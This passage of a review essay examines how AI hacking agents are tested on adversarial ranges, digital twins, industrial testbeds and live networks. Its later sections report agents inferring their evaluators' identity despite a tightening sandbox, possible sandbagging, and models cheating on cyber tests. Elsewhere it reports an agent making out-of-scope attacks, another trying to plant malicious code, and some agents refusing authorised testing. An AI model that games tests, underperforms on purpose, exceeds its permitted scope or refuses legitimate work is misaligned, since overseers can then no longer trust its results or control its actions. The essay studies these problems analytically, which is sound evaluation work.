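The zeros on the 30-machine network may be weak evidence of skilful defence. The defenders made every server unreachable, despite instructions to keep services running. The researchers didn't report a measure of availability, so a defender that shut down the whole company would have received a perfect score. Balassone and colleagues' results suggest that measuring availability matters a lot, since the defenders' success rate in their study more than halved when success required keeping services up.

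The paper declares no competing interests, although some of its authors work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES. Alias Robotics could benefit from the conclusion that a small private model can defend a network, and CYBER RANGES from demand for more elaborate exercises. The paper does report poor results for alias2-mini, which captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench and locked itself out after four hours in the company exercise.

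### Fewer openings or poor adaptation

An attacker may score lower against a defended network because the defender has closed every way in, so that no attacker could have succeeded. It may also score lower because it misses a way in that is still open, perhaps because it is relying on old information. Only the second case would be evidence of poor adaptation.

The loss of openings seems to explain the results on the 30-machine network. An attacker can't get into servers that nobody can reach, however well it adapts. The result with one guarded web server fits this explanation. The defender accidentally cut that server off, which also made an employee's machine unreachable, and the attacker captured 18 flags instead of 20.

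Defenders also did much of their work before the attacker had got very far. On the six-machine network, the central defender finished strengthening the machines in 3 to 11 minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag even without opposition. So the attacker faced a better-protected network more than an active opponent.

The CYBER RANGES exercises came closer to a real contest. On the healthcare and government network, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker then tried other approaches for about six hours, but none worked. We don't know whether any approach would have worked, so this failure doesn't show that the attacker adapted badly. The researchers found weaknesses that the defender had missed, but several were deeper in the network than the attacker got.

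alias2-mini also held the attacker to zero there, but mostly by luck. It put its new firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls and watched a section that the attacker never reached. The network's existing protections, such as strong passwords, kept the attacker out. The same score therefore came from an active opponent in one run and from a well-protected place in the other.

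The best evidence of adaptation to an opponent comes from the company network. The Opus 4.6 defender changed passwords across the network, and the attacker eventually recovered by using information that those changes left behind. That information didn't exist in the undefended network, so the attacker must have learned something about what its opponent had done. But this was a single run, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that results vary enough between runs to need statistical evaluation.

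The published design generally can't show whether an attack failed because the defender had closed off openings or because the attacker adapted poorly. The researchers tested networks without a defender and with a live one, but not a network that a defender had changed and then left. It is therefore unclear how much of each drop came from the new settings and how much from the defender's live responses. The researchers also didn't verify that the defended networks were still solvable, as RangeFactory's designers did for theirs. Opus 4.6 carried out every attack on a defended network, so we don't know whether another model would have coped better with the same defender.

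Chance also makes the timings hard to interpret. Without a defender on the 30-machine network, the attacker captured its first flag after 22 minutes. In one defended run it took 51 minutes, although the only guarded machine was in a section that the attacker never reached. Despite instructions to be discreet, the attacker set off so many alerts that the researchers think their tests probably overestimate how well defenders detect intruders.

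### Comparing attackers under opposition

A newer contest, CyberArena, does compare different attackers. According to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, 12 combinations of model and scaffold played 466 matches of three 20-minute rounds. Each round has new flags, and patches carry over. A team loses points if its service stops working normally, so disconnecting everything is a poor strategy.

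GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 tasks when nobody defended them. By the third round of the contest, they captured the flags on those tasks only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time. A ceiling effect on the undefended tasks hid any difference between the models, but GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed the other two in the contest.

Accumulating patches could explain why all three did worse, but they don't obviously explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's performance dropped the least, unless it faced weaker opponents. It may have, because the organisers chose matches to learn about the models' abilities, not to give every model the same opposition. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had to attack GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the quickest of the 12 models at patching its own service. The models also had to attack and defend at the same time, so some failures may reflect divided attention.

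In one match between those two models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in its own service, along with two variants, but didn't install its fixes until almost 19 minutes into the first round. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the flag within the first minute. An agent that is slow to use what it has learned loses only time in a static range, but against an active opponent that knowledge can quickly lose its value.

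Attack and defence performance correlated at 0.85 across CyberArena's entrants. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this gives little reason to treat attack and defence as separate abilities, although some of the correlation may arise because both scores come from the same matches. On MHBench, alias2-mini defended as well as Opus 4.6 but captured nothing as an attacker. This apparent counterexample probably arose because defending was easier on MHBench, where defenders were not penalised for making a server unreachable.

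Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that tests with opponents will remain useful because better models strengthen both sides. 机器之心 makes a similar case for CyberArena, whose scores are relative, like chess ratings. Relative scores avoid the ceiling effect but are harder to use for capability thresholds. If attackers and defenders improve together, an attacker's success rate could stay the same even as it gets much better at breaking into an ordinary company that has no AI defending it.

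## Digital twins and industrial testbeds

A digital twin is a virtual copy of one particular real system, kept matched to it to a stated degree. A twin would have that system's peculiarities, whereas the designers of a cyber range have to invent them, and even Zero Energy had few. Researchers use twins to study attacks on power grids, factories and computer networks without touching the originals. They have published very few tests of AI agents on twins, so most of the evidence comes from related set-ups.

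### What makes a copy a twin

People use the term "digital twin" loosely. Eckhart, Ekelhart and colleagues (2023), in *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins*, found it applied to machine-learning models, data files about a machine and fault-detection software. *Investigating the Cybersecurity of Smart Grids Based on Cyber-Physical Twin Approach* (2022) requires the twin and the real system to exchange data so that the twin can update its state. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) requires only a virtual replica of an organisation's computer infrastructure. Papadopoulos (2026), in *SEAL-DT*, sets a stricter standard, under which it must be clear what a twin can observe, how accurate and current its information is, and which decisions it may support.

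A twin differs from its relatives in copying one real system and staying in step with it:

| Type | What it is | Copies one particular system? | Stays in step with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model of how a system behaves | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Emulation | Software that reproduces a system's inner workings closely enough to stand in for it | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
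| Cyber range | A network for training and testing | Usually not | No |
| Physical testbed | Real equipment, often on a reduced scale | Usually not | No |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real controllers connected to a simulated process | Usually not | No |
| Digital twin | A virtual copy that can combine simulation, emulation and recorded data | Yes | Yes, to a stated degree |

In a hacking test, a simulation might only record that a server has a certain flaw, whereas an emulation runs the server's actual software, including the flaw. The boundary between digital twins and cyber ranges is less sharp, because operators often adjust a range to resemble the systems its users work with (Route Fifty, *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI*, 2026).

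Digital twins also vary in how closely they track the real system. *Towards Trusted and Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) distinguishes a replication mode, in which the twin mirrors the real system through log files, sensor readings and network traffic, from a simulation mode, in which it runs independently. Attack tests may need the independent mode, since an attack on a connected twin could disturb the real plant. Eckhart and colleagues suggest starting a disconnected twin from a past state of the real system. An agent would then be attacking a snapshot, and in a test that lasts a few hours, the snapshot's age probably matters more than the lack of a live connection.

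### How researchers build twins

Builders can create a digital twin from specifications, such as plans and configuration files, from observations of the real system, or from both. Eckhart and Ekelhart's early framework was meant to generate the virtual environment automatically from specifications of the physical system, according to *A Digital Twin Framework for Cyber Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). They later added a way to keep the twin current by passively monitoring the real devices' inputs and outputs, and used it to detect attacks on a testbed. *Advancing Security with Digital Twins* (2025) describes another of their trials, in which the twin detected an attacker secretly intercepting messages between devices in the virtual environment.

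*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* divides building a digital twin of an ordinary computer network into three tasks: replicating the relevant machines and network conditions, emulating the people involved (attackers, defenders and ordinary users), and adding monitoring. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) describes a twin of a 64-server network built this way. The researchers used it to estimate the parameters of a mathematical model of the network and to evaluate an automated defender. The attacker chose from a fixed list of actions, so the evaluation didn't test how well an attacker could adapt.

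How a digital twin is built affects which of the original system's quirks it reproduces, including those that could interest an intruder. Specifications describe the system its engineers intended, so a twin built from them will lack a forgotten server or an unreported change to a setting. Recorded traffic would reveal an old payroll server connecting to the new one every night, but it might not reveal a weakness that nobody had ever triggered.

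### How to judge a copy

Fidelity is how closely a twin resembles the original. Eckhart and colleagues break it down into several properties. Completeness is the share of the relevant components and physical properties that the twin covers. Abstraction is how much detail it leaves out. Accuracy is how close its values are to the real ones, and the usual measures of error apply:

absolute error = |twin's value − real value|

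relative error = absolute error ÷ |real value|.

If a tank is 80% full and its twin shows 78%, the absolute error is 2 percentage points and the relative error is 2.5%.

The amount of detail can differ at each level of the system:

| Level | Less detailed copy | More detailed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Models traffic as overall flows | Reproduces individual packets or runs the full networking software |
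| Software | Models the main states a computer can be in | Runs the computer's complete software |
| Physical process | Uses simplified equations | Uses fuller equations, checked against measurements |

For a connected twin, testers can also measure the average delay before it reflects a change and the average time between mismatches.

All these measures require something to compare the twin with, and nobody has a complete description of a real plant. Eckhart and colleagues therefore recommend a "fidelity referent", a written account of what engineers know about the system. They also caution that matching data points doesn't prove that the twin behaves like the original. A twin could match its plant's readings for months and still respond differently to an attack, because attackers deliberately create conditions that rarely occur in normal operation. *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins* (2021)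 treats how to measure fidelity as an open question.

### Physical testbeds

Researchers can avoid doubts about simulated physics by building a small plant. The best-known example is the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the university's security research centre commissioned it in March 2015 with funding from Singapore's Ministry of Defence and guidance from the national water agency. The testbed occupies about 90 square metres (*Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning*, 2024) and treats water in six stages, from raw intake to reverse osmosis and membrane cleaning. Each stage has its own programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as pumps and valves.

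SWaT is a scaled-down water treatment plant, but it isn't a twin of any particular plant. It still has its own idiosyncrasies, and an attacker has to deal with real water. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes a contest in which six teams of people attacked it. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues published recordings of the plant running normally and under attack. These recordings are useful for testing software that detects attacks, but they can't be used to test an attacking agent because they don't respond to its actions.

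The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States runs scale models of facilities including a water treatment plant, a freight rail yard and a hydroelectric dam (PNNL, 2024). Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 on the model water plant in summer 2025. A person gave the agent, called ALOHA, a written description of an attack, and ALOHA reconstructed it so that defenders could test their protections. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that reconstructing an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, a task that typically takes weeks.

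One of the researchers said ALOHA adapts attacks to particular hardware, software and environments. But the published figures measure speed, and neither organisation gave a success rate. The agent also had a description of the attack, human guidance and ready-made tools, so it isn't clear how much it had to discover for itself.

### From simulation to emulated machines

No published study appears to have tested a language-model attacker on a synchronised twin of a working plant or company network. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a language-model defender that tries out repairs on a replica of an attacked system before anyone applies them to the real one. Earlier agents that learned by trial and error rarely ran outside a simulator. Of the 11 earlier studies that Ondřej and colleagues compared, only two appear to have run agents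 outside one. One demonstrated automated defence on an industrial testbed of about ten machines, and the other was NASimEmu.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) provides a simulator and an emulator that accept the same actions. An agent can train quickly in the simulator, where the network exists only as a list of facts in memory. It can then move unchanged to the emulator, which consists of virtual machines with real operating systems. There, software translates the agent's actions into commands and summarises the results in the format that the agent saw in training.

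The researchers trained an agent on two types of small simulated network, then ran it on one emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. By step 17 it had retrieved sensitive data from one of the machines. Network connections and attacks sometimes failed for no obvious reason, which didn't happen in the simulator. The agent coped by repeating the failed action, which it usually did because it had no memory and a failure left its view of the network unchanged.

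Janisch and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator is realistic. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single run, which they describe as qualitative. They also generated the emulated network from the same kind of description as the simulated ones, so the agent moved from a model to machines built to match it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues maintain that agents trained on such abstract lists of actions don't transfer to production infrastructure, and one run on a matching emulator doesn't refute their claim.

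It is also somewhat unclear how new the network was. The main account describes its layout as one from training, which may have helped the agent guess which section held the sensitive data. An appendix gives a different layout, but the command recorded there specifies the one from training. If the layout was familiar, the agent was applying a pattern it had learned earlier more than discovering something about this particular network.

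The simulator also leaves out several details that differ between real networks, so an agent trained there gets no practice with them. It doesn't model passwords that an intruder finds and reuses, and it assumes that an attack will work whenever the service it targets is running. Its firewalls can only allow or block all traffic between two sections of the network.

### Language models and industrial equipment

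Tests of language-model agents on industrial equipment have been more informative, though they still have not used digital twins. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about electricity substations: 30 on configuration files from real hardware, 30 on recorded network traffic and 21 on live emulated devices. Without specialised tools, GPT-5.1 scored 95.7% on the files, 85.0% on the traffic and 60.1% on the live devices.

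The models were good at reading the local details in the files, such as which devices are present and how they connect. Much of their difficulty with the live tasks was in communicating with industrial equipment, which is a general technical skill, rather than in using those details. Tools that handled the industrial protocols raised GPT-5.1's score on these tasks to 98.1% and raised the score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, from 25.5% to 82.4%. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that their emulated devices can't replace research on manufacturers' own software.

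In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected real controllers of four commercial models to four simulated processes, such as a tank and a heating system. They asked agents to push each process into a harmful state and keep it there for 30 seconds. The agents knew the controller's address, the process and the goal, but not which protocol the controller used, how its program worked or which of its variables affected the process. Some of this missing information is public knowledge about a product, but the variables are specific to one installation.

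The researchers first ran every combination for an hour without an agent, to check that it stayed stable. They then used a script with inside knowledge to check that the goal was reachable. Five models made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations, with up to 100 actions and an hour per attempt. They succeeded in 75 of 240 attempts (31.3%), and GPT-5.5 was responsible for half of those successes:

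| Model | Successful attempts (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Many agents failed before they could communicate with the controller. On two of the controllers, 118 of 120 attempts obtained a valid reading, but on the other two only 24 of 120 did. Of the 142 attempts that obtained a valid reading, 137 went on to change a variable that affected the process. Changing such a variable is the most clearly local part of the task, and this high success rate may make it look easier than it is. The grader gave credit for the first relevant change whether or not the agent understood it, and the controllers ran programs written for the benchmark. A working plant's control program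 could be much harder to understand.

Of those 137 attempts, 62 then failed to achieve the physical goal. Success at this last stage varied considerably with the process, from 25 of 34 attempts on the single tank to 11 of 33 on a system of four connected tanks.

Zhou and colleagues also ran 90 attempts with more information about the state of the process. Successes rose to 57, from 38 in matching attempts without it. By contrast, AgentCyberRange's network map made almost no difference to its agents. The extra readings may have helped more because they showed the agent how the process was responding, whereas a map describes a layout only once.

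In the comparison most relevant to digital twins, a software version that used one common protocol replaced the real controllers. All 60 attempts on the software version changed a relevant variable, compared with 57.1% on the real controllers, and overall success rose from 31.3% to 50.0%. Testing on a software copy would therefore have made the agents look considerably more dangerous than they were on the real equipment.

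The variety of protocols explains the gap between software and physical controllers better than the use of real hardware does. One of the physical controllers used the same protocol as the software version, and 58 of 60 attempts on it obtained a valid reading. Among attempts that got as far as changing a relevant variable, success was similar on software (50.0%) and real controllers (54.7%). A digital twin could preserve the variety of protocols if its builders managed to emulate each controller faithfully.

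The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker testbed could provide more evidence of this kind. It lets testers change the environment, tools or instructions and measure the effect of each change on an agent, according to *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). The July announcement included no results.

### Are twins worth the trouble?

In principle, a digital twin copied from a company's long-established network could contain most of what Zero Energy lacked, including odd server names, outdated machines and home-made software. Testers could also return the twin to a saved state after each attempt, so every agent faced the same conditions. A physical testbed is harder to reset, and a failed experiment can damage it.

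Cost is the most obvious objection. A software copy is usually cheaper than a physical plant, but Eckhart and colleagues warn that copying nearly every component in detail takes considerable work or is infeasible. Industrial controllers are especially difficult to copy because manufacturers keep much of the software secret. The money also buys a copy of only one system, so the results would be useful to its owner but, as with Zero Energy, would reveal little about other networks.

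Human behaviour is harder still to copy. Builders can add emulated users who open files and visit websites, but these users do only what their programmers thought of. A night shift's habit of sharing an account will appear in the twin only if somebody noticed it and added it. Twins therefore have much the same limitation as ordinary ranges when it comes to human behaviour, one of the six kinds of idiosyncrasy.

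An agent's result on a digital twin is hard to interpret when the twin's fidelity is uncertain. The agent may fail because the twin lacks a weakness that the real plant has, or succeed because of a mistake in the twin. Eckhart and colleagues worry about a false sense of assurance. That danger seems greatest when an agent fails, since the owner may then decide that the real plant is safe. No published study seems to have run the same agent on a twin and on a generic version of the same system, so it is unknown how much the twin's added detail changes the result.

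An accurate twin is also sensitive, because it could give an attacker a map of the plant and a place to practise. Eckhart and colleagues note that even a twin used as a decoy can disclose valuable information about the real system. Owners therefore have reason to keep both the twin and any successful attacks on it secret, which may be partly why so few tests have appeared. But this secrecy also stops outsiders from checking how good the copy was. Zhou and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using their own controllers and simple simulated processes, and by withholding the details of successful attacks. As a result, their test didn't represent any particular plant.

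## Tests on live systems

Testing an agent on an organisation's real network avoids the question of how closely a copy matches it. Companies already hire outside penetration testers, whom they authorise to attack their networks and report flaws for staff to repair. Researchers have begun giving AI agents the same job.

### What a working network offers

A working network can have things that Zero Energy lacked, such as real users and old systems. It also has settings that somebody changed and forgot about. Nobody designed it as a test, so an agent can't assume that there is a way in.

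An agent can succeed on a real network without adapting to it, because it can find ordinary mistakes, such as a manufacturer's default password, with the checks it would run anywhere. Testers have to examine the agent's logs to tell whether it adapted.

### What it gives up

Testers can't return a live network to a saved state. Its users keep changing things, and its owner will want to repair a serious flaw soon after hearing about it, so the next agent may face a different network. This makes models hard to compare. Testers could average out luck by running each model many times, but few owners would allow that on a network people depend on.

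Testers also have no complete list of the network's flaws, so they can count the flaws an agent found but not the ones it missed. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes et al., 2026) proposes repeated runs and a list of known flaws that testers keep up to date. This would make comparisons fairer, but the list still couldn't include flaws that nobody has found.

Live tests can also do damage. A large scan can slow down a service, and some attacks corrupt data, so testers forbid destructive actions and watch the agents closely. Agents with internet access can endanger outsiders, as AISI discovered in 2026 when one tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

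### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

The most detailed public live test is a Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). It compared AI agents with ten professional testers on a university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, and the researchers neither added nor removed any. Every tester had an account with a student's permissions and the same kind of virtual machine to work from. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours over four days.

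ARTEMIS is a scaffold the researchers built for the study. A supervising model keeps notes and a task list, and gives sub-agents jobs, each with its own written instructions. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. When a session ends, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the model's memory and continues, so it can run for many hours.

One configuration used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated between five supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first 10 hours. A person watched every agent and could stop it, but didn't guide it.

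Each valid flaw earned points for its severity (W) and for how difficult it was to find (D) and exploit (E):

score if the tester exploited the flaw = W + D + E

score if the tester only confirmed it = W + D − 0.2E.

Both difficulties run from 1 to 10, and W runs from 1 for a purely informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw. A critical flaw with D = 2 and E = 8 would therefore earn 18 points if the tester exploited it and 8.4 if not. These are some of the results:

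| Place | Tester | Valid findings | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
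| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS, using a mix of models, beat nine of the ten professionals, although it led the next one by fewer points than a single critical flaw was worth. The winning professional had done a lot of reconnaissance before the recorded session began. Knowing this particular network may have helped, but someone that skilled might have won anyway.

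Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 configuration, which came seventh. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

GPT-5's score depended heavily on the scaffold. It scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. Three other agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance. On the Cybench puzzles, however, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. Those percentages correspond to 18 and 17 tasks out of 37, and the researchers attributed the difference to chance.

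So a generic test did not reveal a difference between scaffolds that was large on a real network. Persistence probably explains much of that difference. Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours, while ARTEMIS kept going, and the scoring rewards every additional flaw found. Each agent had only one scored run, so it is risky to attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS configurations to their models, as Lin and colleagues do.

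### Where the agents did worse

Graphical interfaces were one of ARTEMIS's weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw in a remote-control tool that they could open in a browser. ARTEMIS found lesser flaws in the same tool, reported them and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to investigate further after a discovery. ARTEMIS had found the relevant machine but made too little use of it, which resembles inference without use.

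ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms. In one case it reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. Its two configurations had 18% and 45% of their reports rejected as duplicates or invalid, while eight of the professionals had none rejected.

Working without a browser helped ARTEMIS once. One server was so old that modern browsers couldn't load its page, and the professionals gave up on it. Both ARTEMIS configurations got in from the command line. The server's age was a quirk of this network, but ARTEMIS didn't have to infer much from it because it wasn't using a browser.

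The researchers then chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 configuration hints at five levels of detail. It had one attempt of up to two hours for each flaw at each level. It found the right flaw in 7 of 12 attempts with the three more detailed levels, but in only 1 of 8 with the two less detailed ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. The overall pattern supports this conclusion, but single attempts are erratic. For example, ARTEMIS found the remote-control flaw when it was told only which machine to examine, but missed it when given the fullest hint.

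### How much adaptation the university network required

The difficulty ratings suggest that testers needed little adaptation to do well. Of the nine valid flaws that the mixed-model configuration found, five had a detection rating of 1 or 2, meaning that they were part of a product's documented behaviour or detectable with an ordinary scanner. None of the nine was rated above 4, and no tester found a flaw rated above 6. The difficulty was mostly in finding the neglected machines among 8,000. Which machines those were is specific to this network, but an agent can find them by checking every machine in the same way. ARTEMIS was good at this because it could run up to eight sub-agents at once.

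Some of the adaptation may also have come from people. Lin and colleagues say they designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing the first version's approach with that of the professional who came third. If the scored runs used the second version, that professional's experience of the same network had already influenced the agent's design.

The defences weren't entirely realistic either, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, and AISI has since seen much stronger models solve Zero Energy.

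### Identical networks for people and agents

A fair comparison is possible on a network built for the test but not on a live one. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 40 people a separate copy of the same network and eight hours to attack it. They paired participants by experience and let one member of each pair use Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same agent also attempted the task alone. The researchers scored the results with the ARTEMIS study's points for severity but not its points for difficulty.

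| Tester | Average score | Found a flaw on an internal machine |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| People with AI | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| The agent alone (one run) | 76 | No |

The agent outscored the average person in both groups but never got beyond the outer section of the network, where it collected 22 findings. ARTEMIS's score is also a sum of separate findings, so its second place doesn't show that it could have gotten deep into the university's network, where local knowledge would probably matter more.

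The agent also made 73 attempts on targets outside the permitted area. Yu and colleagues could allow and count these attempts, but supervisors on a live network would have had to stop the run. Lin and colleagues did not see this behaviour in their agents.

Practitioners report related problems. Yu and colleagues surveyed 159 people who use language models for penetration testing and asked each to name up to two frequent problems. The most common answers were poor handling of complex environments and their changing state (39.6%) and misunderstanding the environment or the direction of the attack (37.1%). *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which similarly found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. An agent that forgets a password has learned a detail of its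 environment but failed to use it, which could be a failure of adaptation or simply of memory.

### AISI's own cloud platform

AISI has also tested its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a staging version of the platform, a separate installation with no real users or data. In that respect it was closer to a digital twin than to a live system. But it contained configuration mistakes that nobody had planted, and AISI reports that the findings applied equally to the platform its researchers use.

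The team tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that such a researcher shouldn't see. In the third, a security expert directed the model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

The code review was the easiest to start but took the most human time. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, and experienced engineers found that many were overstated or couldn't be exploited. Sometimes the model had overlooked a protection elsewhere in the code, and in other cases AISI had deliberately accepted the risk. The models knew what a weakness generally looks like but failed to infer the local facts that determined how serious it was on this platform.

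The other two methods both uncovered a previously unknown mistake in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive and doubted a routine review would have revealed it. One model found the attack using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

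This is better evidence of adaptation than the ARTEMIS results, because the attack worked only because of a mistake in one organisation's configuration. The autonomous agent found the weakness without an expert choosing its next move, although AISI's engineers had built the test and set the goal. But general knowledge of Amazon's cloud must have helped too, and AISI didn't run the models on a standard set-up to see how far that knowledge alone would get them.

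The comparison between models is much less informative. AISI reports that the models had different strengths and that all of them found something worth fixing, but it doesn't name them or give their scores. We don't know how many models missed the five-step attack, or how often the model that found it would do so again. So the study can't show whether the models with the best generic scores were also the best at adapting.

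The defences were more realistic than the university's because the staging version had the same monitoring as the real platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

### Government code and classified systems

A larger British project examined real code instead of running systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to scan their public code. The teams found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The organisations already knew about some of these and had protections in place.

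Public code contains custom software, one of the main kinds of idiosyncrasy, but it doesn't fully show how an organisation has set up its machines. Humans also helped extensively. The teams built their own scaffolds, and experts checked the important findings. In one scaffold, several agents challenged each other's conclusions, and one agent downgraded a weakness after finding that there was a backup mechanism. AISI's code reviewers had often missed such protections. The Centre concluded that with a good scaffold, many leading models are about equally good at scanning code. This suggests that the scaffold can handle part of the adaptation, though the Centre didn't publish results for each model.

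American intelligence agencies have tested Anthropic's Mythos model on classified systems, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Few targets could be more realistic, but public accounts of the result disagree. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. An anonymous official later said that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

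## When an agent adapts to the test itself

Every test relies on infrastructure that its designers don't think of as part of the problem. In a cyber range, this includes the servers it runs on and the software that records the agent's actions and checks its answers. This infrastructure has idiosyncrasies too, such as a setting that the testers forgot to change. An agent that is good at noticing local details may notice these as well, and some of them could help it reach the goal without attacking the simulated company.

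An agent might take the flag from the grading software instead of from the network that the testers wanted it to attack. It would have adapted, because it inferred a fact about its environment and used it, but its success would not be evidence that it could break into a company. Such shortcuts are a problem for any test of hacking ability, and especially for a test of adaptation, because the agents that adapt best may also be the most likely to find them.

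### An agent that identified its testers

In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment on the inference half of this problem alone, using the open-source agent OpenClaw. The researchers put the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely) and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first, they blocked all outside network access except the connection to the language models the agent needed.

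The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of the AISI employee who was operating the agent. It worked out part of AISI's cloud set-up and reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information.

This is a rare published observation of inference without an attack. Finding the facts was the whole task, and no manual could have supplied the operator's name. But the post gives no success rate and doesn't compare models, so we can't tell from it whether the models that infer best are also the best hackers. The researchers had also told the agent to look, and an agent in the middle of an attack might not look without being told to.

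An agent can change its behavior based on what it learns about a test. OpenClaw concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about AISI's work. AISI worries that an agent that reaches this conclusion might deliberately underperform to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score could then result from the agent inferring that it was being tested, rather than from failing to learn enough about its environment. Removing the identifying details may not prevent this, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

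### Prohibited shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, analyses how often models try to get around the institute's cyber tests. It defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, and that aims to reach the goal by a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

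AISI used another AI model to read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning where available, and flag any cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases they had found by hand. It may still have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. No prompt specifically told a model to cheat, but every model in the analysis tried to in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

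| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

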